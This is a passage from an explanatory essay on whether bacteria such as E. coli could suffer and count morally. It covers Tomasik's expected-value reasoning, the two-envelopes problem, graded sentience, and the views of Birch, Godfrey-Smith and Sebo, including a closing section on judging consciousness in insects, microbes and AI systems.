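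Birch has suggested that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities possible, so in an animal they should appear and disappear together. Researchers could test this in bees by presenting a stimulus so briefly that it no longer supports demanding kinds of learning, while simpler responses to it continue. Experiments on *E. coli* could also help, if they found a stressor that the cell sometimes handled with its ordinary separate pathways and sometimes with a set of more flexible abilities that switched on together. Such a finding would be hard to dismiss as a product of animal-centred criteria. Biologists would still have to rule out a sigma factor turning on several unrelated genes at once, which already happens in *E. coli* whenever RpoS rises.

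## Whether bacteria should count in moral decisions

People guard against unlikely harms when the harm would be very large. If a dam had a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year, and its failure would kill ten million people, the expected number of deaths would be ten, and its owners would be reckless to ignore the risk. *E. coli* shows few signs of feeling anything, but nobody can put the probability that it does at exactly zero, and bacteria vastly outnumber people.

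### Multiplying by 10³⁰

Brian Tomasik works through the consequences on his website, Reducing Suffering, where he puts the number of bacteria on Earth at about 10³⁰. The calculation has three factors:

expected total = number of bacteria × probability that they suffer × moral weight of each one

Moral weight here means how much one bacterium's suffering would count, if it did suffer, compared with one human's. If the probability that a bacterium suffers times its moral weight is 10⁻²⁰, the roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth would together count as much as 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10¹⁰, humans, which is about the number alive today.

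Nobody has measured the 10⁻²⁰ figure, though. The table shows the effect of changing it, with one human counted as 1. The last column covers only the bacteria in one person's body, whose number Ron Sender and colleagues estimated in 2016 at about 4 × 10¹³.

| Probability × weight | All bacteria | Bacteria in one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁸ | 40 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 0.0000004 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
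| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The first row uses a discount that Tomasik once called very conservative. He thought the lowest probability he could reasonably give to bacteria being sentient was 10⁻⁸, and the lowest he could give to weighting them almost as heavily as large animals, if they were sentient, was 10⁻². Even after a further reduction, he estimated that bacteria were hundreds of times more important than insects. In the first row, the bacteria in a patient's gut matter more than the patient, so a doctor would need a very good reason to prescribe antibiotics. In the second row, the bacteria matter less than a millionth as much as the patient.

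We are unlikely to find enough evidence to determine which row is right. Suppose we are uncertain only about the probability that bacteria feel. A discovery ten times more likely if they feel than if they don't would multiply a tiny probability by ten, so moving from the third row to the second would take ten independent discoveries like that. The stress response is about equally likely whether or not bacteria feel, so it would hardly change the probability.

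The same product of probability and weight can also describe very different situations. Bacteria might be certain to suffer, with a weight of 10⁻²⁰ each, or they might have a weight of 1/100 and a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of suffering. In the second case they almost certainly don't suffer, and the expected total of 10¹⁰ comes entirely from the tiny chance of suffering equal to that of 10²⁸ people. Tomasik compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies living as if God exists. Many people who would repair the dam wouldn't base their lives on a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

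The number of bacteria is also uncertain, though much less so. In the estimate Tomasik cites, most bacteria live deep underground or beneath the sea floor, where a generation may last a thousand years or more. Researchers who later sampled the seabed under the South Pacific found 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer cells than at the same depths in seabed communities studied earlier. *E. coli* makes up very little of the total. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues estimated in 2010 that there are about 10²⁰ *E. coli* cells, so if each counted 10⁻²⁰ as much as a person, the whole species would count about as much as one person.

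### The two-envelopes problem

Tomasik now thinks many calculations of this kind are faulty because they repeat the mistake in the two-envelopes puzzle. Someone offers you two sealed envelopes, one with twice as much money as the other. You choose one and call the amount in it *x*. The other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, which averages 1.25*x*, so swapping seems better. But the same reasoning would favor swapping if you had chosen the other envelope.

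Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a moral version. Two elephants and a human are about to be in pain, and you can spare either the human or both elephants. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an outdated figure that Tomasik keeps for simplicity. You think there is a 50% chance that every individual counts equally and a 50% chance that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons.

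| | Value of sparing the elephants, if sparing the human is 1 | Value of sparing the human, if sparing the elephants is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals count equally | 2 | 0.5 |
| Neurons count | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each choice looks 25% better than the other, depending on which one you use as the unit.

The problem disappears if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose everyone agrees that what matters is how fast certain neurons fire, but nobody has measured this in elephants. We can then use firing rate as a common unit for both species and calculate expected values consistently. But moral theories with different accounts of what matters have no such common unit. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change how that theory ranks actions, yet it makes the theory dominate any average with the other.

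For bacteria, the choice of whose moral weight to fix at 1 has an enormous effect. Suppose you think a bacterium's weight is equally likely to be 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰ of a human's. If you fix the human's weight at 1, the bacterium's average weight is 5 × 10⁻²¹, and all the bacteria on Earth together count as much as five billion people. If you fix the bacterium's weight at 1 instead, the human's weight is either 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰, which averages to 5 × 10³⁹, and all the bacteria on Earth together count for less than a billionth of one person.

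*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for fixing the human value, with some adjustments. This is a natural choice because people know from experience how bad human pain is, and learning about elephants doesn't make a toothache less bad. Fixing the human value works best when the uncertainty is about how closely another creature's experience resembles ours, and is less convincing when two theories disagree about why human pain matters. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some ways of averaging are inappropriate, but denies that the problem undermines Rethink Priorities' project to compare welfare across species.

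Tomasik agrees that the wager's multiplication can work if sentience is all or nothing and the only doubt is whether bacteria have it, but he doesn't think sentience is like that. In a note added in 2016, he called his earlier talk of a "probability of sentience" confused, because he had come to see many disagreements about consciousness as mostly ethical, not factual.

### Graded sentience

Tomasik treats sentience as a matter of degree. He sees no point at which adding one small ability suddenly makes an organism conscious. He isn't persuaded by the popular comparison to water suddenly boiling, since some molecules escape from water well below 100 °C. He thinks bacteria have rudiments of what goes on in brains, so he gives them some weight, though very little. He would probably let vast numbers of bacteria be born and soon die to save one mouse, or even one mosquito, from the same fate.

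Someone who takes this view doesn't have to average over rival theories, but still has to multiply each organism's moral weight by the number of organisms. On Tomasik's figures, the world has about 10¹⁸ insects and 10³⁰ bacteria, or a trillion bacteria for every insect. Bacteria therefore matter less than insects overall only if each one has less than a trillionth of an insect's moral weight. Tomasik says he cares less about an insect-sized mass of bacteria than about the insect itself. A fruit fly has a mass of about a milligram, as much as a billion *E. coli* cells, so his judgement implies that a bacterium has less than a billionth of the fly's moral weight. Bacteria could still matter up to a thousand times more than insects overall. To rule this out, he needs a further judgement about how steeply moral weight falls as organisms become simpler.

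He thinks the interests of bacteria and animals probably don't conflict in practice, and that what helps animals usually helps bacteria. He also suggests handling moral uncertainty with a "moral parliament" instead of averaging across views. Each view a person finds plausible acts like a faction, and the factions bargain over how to divide time and money. A faction that cares about bacteria might get a small research budget, but it couldn't take over everything just because there are so many bacteria.

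### A case for research

One argument for studying suffering in microorganisms can start with how people decide who can suffer, rather than with how many microorganisms there are. People usually look for similarities to themselves. Most accept that other humans can suffer, then other mammals, and many now include fish and perhaps insects. Each step relaxes the standard. Moving from signals between nerve cells to signals within a single cell relaxes it again, and someone who accepted the earlier steps should give this one at least some credence. Biologists invented the term "nervous system" to describe anatomy, and the set of things that have one may not match the set of things that suffer. Intuition is also a poor guide, because our ancestors couldn't see microbes and gained nothing from sensing how they felt.

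But many small steps can add up to a large change, so the size of each step matters. If confidence halves at each of five steps, about 3% remains at the end. If it falls to a tenth each time, only 0.001% remains. The argument gives a reason not to drop confidence straight to zero, but it doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Critics such as Woodruff, responding to Reber, object that biochemistry already explains what bacteria do, though this doesn't by itself rule out feeling. Another objection is that "important if true" would justify studying astrology too. It would if importance were the only reason offered, but astrologers' predictions have failed in tests, whereas whether bacteria feel is still an open question largely because nobody knows how to test it.

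Critics also ask whether a star might be in agony because it is so hot. Supporters answer that stars don't respond to damage as organisms do. That difference is real, but it makes the case for bacterial experience depend on damage responses, which human cells also have. The critics' more useful suggestion is to study how biochemistry gives rise to consciousness in general. This research would be valuable whatever it found, and if it showed that neurons were necessary, the probability that bacteria are conscious would fall sharply.

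### Which way to help

Even someone who had decided how much moral weight to give bacteria would need to know which states are bad for them. Biologists can say what threatens an *E. coli* cell's survival, but not whether overheating feels worse to it than starving, or whether steady growth feels like anything. Tomasik wonders whether being boiled is more "painful" for a bacterium than dying in stomach acid, but has no way to find out.

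Killing bacteria might make things worse. Tomasik points out that disinfectant usually leaves their food behind, so other bacteria eat it later and also die. If dying is the worst part of a bacterium's life, disinfecting a kitchen adds to the suffering. Disinfecting also keeps the surface free of bacteria for a few hours, which prevents some suffering if their ordinary life is unpleasant, or some pleasure if it is pleasant.

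Feeding bacteria is also hard to judge. After one oil spill, microbes feeding on the oil multiplied to an estimated 10²³. Tomasik counts this as an increase in possible suffering. For similar reasons, he suggests that burning organic matter may be better than letting it rot, leaving aside the effect on the climate. Someone who thought that well-fed bacteria enjoy growing would draw the opposite conclusion.

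How many bacteria die is almost as uncertain as how bad their deaths are. If 10³⁰ bacteria each divided about every seven hours and their total stayed constant, roughly 10²⁹ would die every hour. If they divided once every thousand years, as many underground cells may, about 10²³ would die every hour, a million times fewer.

### Birch's alternative to multiplying

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who led the British report on octopuses and crabs, proposes a method that doesn't require guessing an exponent. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He argues that societies should then debate which precautions are proportionate, for instance in citizens' panels.

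An *investigation priority* does not yet qualify as a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends asking which of these categories, if either, a system belongs to, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

| Category | Birch's examples |
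|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Adult vertebrates, octopuses, many crabs, adult insects |
| Investigation priority | Spiders, snails, insect larvae, nematode worms such as *C. elegans* |
| Neither | Plants, single-celled organisms |

Birch accepts that people may speculate about feeling in single cells, but thinks they shouldn't present it as a realistic possibility with evidence behind it. Reber, Baluška and Miller had claimed that if one removes the references to neurons from Birch's pain criteria, "prokaryotes fit the criteria very nicely". Birch checked the evidence they cited in a 2021 review. For avoidance learning, he found only Jennings's informal observations from the early 1900s of *Stentor*, a large single-celled organism that isn't a bacterium. For decision-making, they cited a magazine article about random gene activity in *E. coli*, in which the author playfully suggested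 that the bacterium has free will.

His second condition excludes bacteria even for someone who thinks they are quite likely sentient. If nobody knows whether disinfecting or feeding bacteria makes them better off, nobody can design a precaution. This is a strong practical argument, because a duty can't guide anyone if it could equally require opposite actions.

Tomasik could object that creatures just below a threshold get no protection whether there are ten of them or 10³⁰. The investigation category partly addresses this objection, because creatures in it should be studied even before there is enough evidence to justify protecting them. But single-celled organisms aren't in that category either. Birch would probably have to add them if well-controlled experiments showed that an individual bacterium learns to avoid harm.

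### Whether anything matters besides feeling

All these approaches assume that bacteria matter only if they feel. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) examines a different basis for moral concern, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that we have duties to animals because they pursue what is good for them. Korsgaard restricts this view to sentient animals, but Godfrey-Smith argues that all cellular life pursues its own good, because it detects what is happening around it and responds in its own interest. An ethics based purely on such agency would seem to include *E. coli*.

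Godfrey-Smith holds that "in the absence of sentience, agency does not matter", although it matters a great deal in complex beings like humans. He admits that this position is not very systematic. He argues that respect for agency developed to govern relations between people, and that people's choices are so unlike a simple organism's responses that there is little reason to extend the same respect to it. He thinks people discover which organisms are sentient but decide where to draw the boundary of moral concern, a decision they can make more or less reasonably.

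Like Tomasik, he thinks sentience comes in degrees, and he accepts that some beings might deserve more moral consideration than others. But he thinks nervous systems help explain why anything is felt, and that organisms without them lack something necessary for experience. On this view, a snail could deserve a little moral consideration, but bacteria would deserve none, even if there are 10³⁰ of them.

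### Insects, microbes and AI systems

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, sees the same problem in insects, microbes and artificial intelligence. In his 2023 paper *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, he asked what utilitarians, who aim to produce as much welfare as possible, should say about beings that might each have very little welfare but exist in huge numbers. If these beings have enough welfare in total, utilitarians should put them ahead of humans. If utilitarians also multiply each being's possible welfare by the probability that it is sentient, they may have to do so even when that probability is extremely low, which Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging". He thinks utilitarians should accept these implications in theory but may be able to avoid them in practice.

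In other work that year, Sebo and Robert Long argued that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, such as one in a thousand. They thought some AI systems would pass this test by 2030. Tomasik's probability for a bacterium, 10⁻⁸, is 100,000 times lower than one in a thousand. A threshold keeps the smallest probabilities from dominating moral decisions, but someone has to choose it and still estimate the probability. In a review of a book by Birch and one by Sebo, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we don't know which entities are conscious, how to test for consciousness, or what its ethical implications are.

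Reber and colleagues argue that every cell is sentient, including bacteria, and that only living cells meet the requirements for sentience. These requirements are a cell membrane, a system that integrates information across the whole cell, and a memory that the cell can retrieve and use. Computers can store memories and combine information, so they are excluded largely because they lack a cell membrane. Reber and colleagues don't explain why a boundary made of fat molecules should allow feeling when other boundaries don't. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that ordinary computers could have minds like ours, because the fine details of how neurons work may matter, but he expects that artificial systems built more like brains will soon enter the grey area that simple animals occupy.

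Birch's main worry about AI is that large language models can write convincingly about their feelings whether or not they have any, because they learn to continue text from an immense amount of human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, fear and joy. Birch calls this the *gaming problem* and stresses that it requires no intention to deceive. He compares it to a robot patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard. A person's pained face is good evidence of pain, but the robot makes one because engineers programmed it to.

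An *E. coli* cell has no information about what people find convincing, so its retreat from acid can't be an imitation of human distress, though for other reasons the retreat is weak evidence of feeling. Birch doesn't think anyone can judge whether a language model is conscious from what it writes, so he recommends looking inside the system for the kinds of processing that matter in theories of consciousness.

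He nevertheless treats language models, but not bacteria, as an investigation priority. He argues that biologists already understand the internal mechanisms of single-celled organisms well and have no reason to expect them to change quickly, whereas nobody can say the same of AI.
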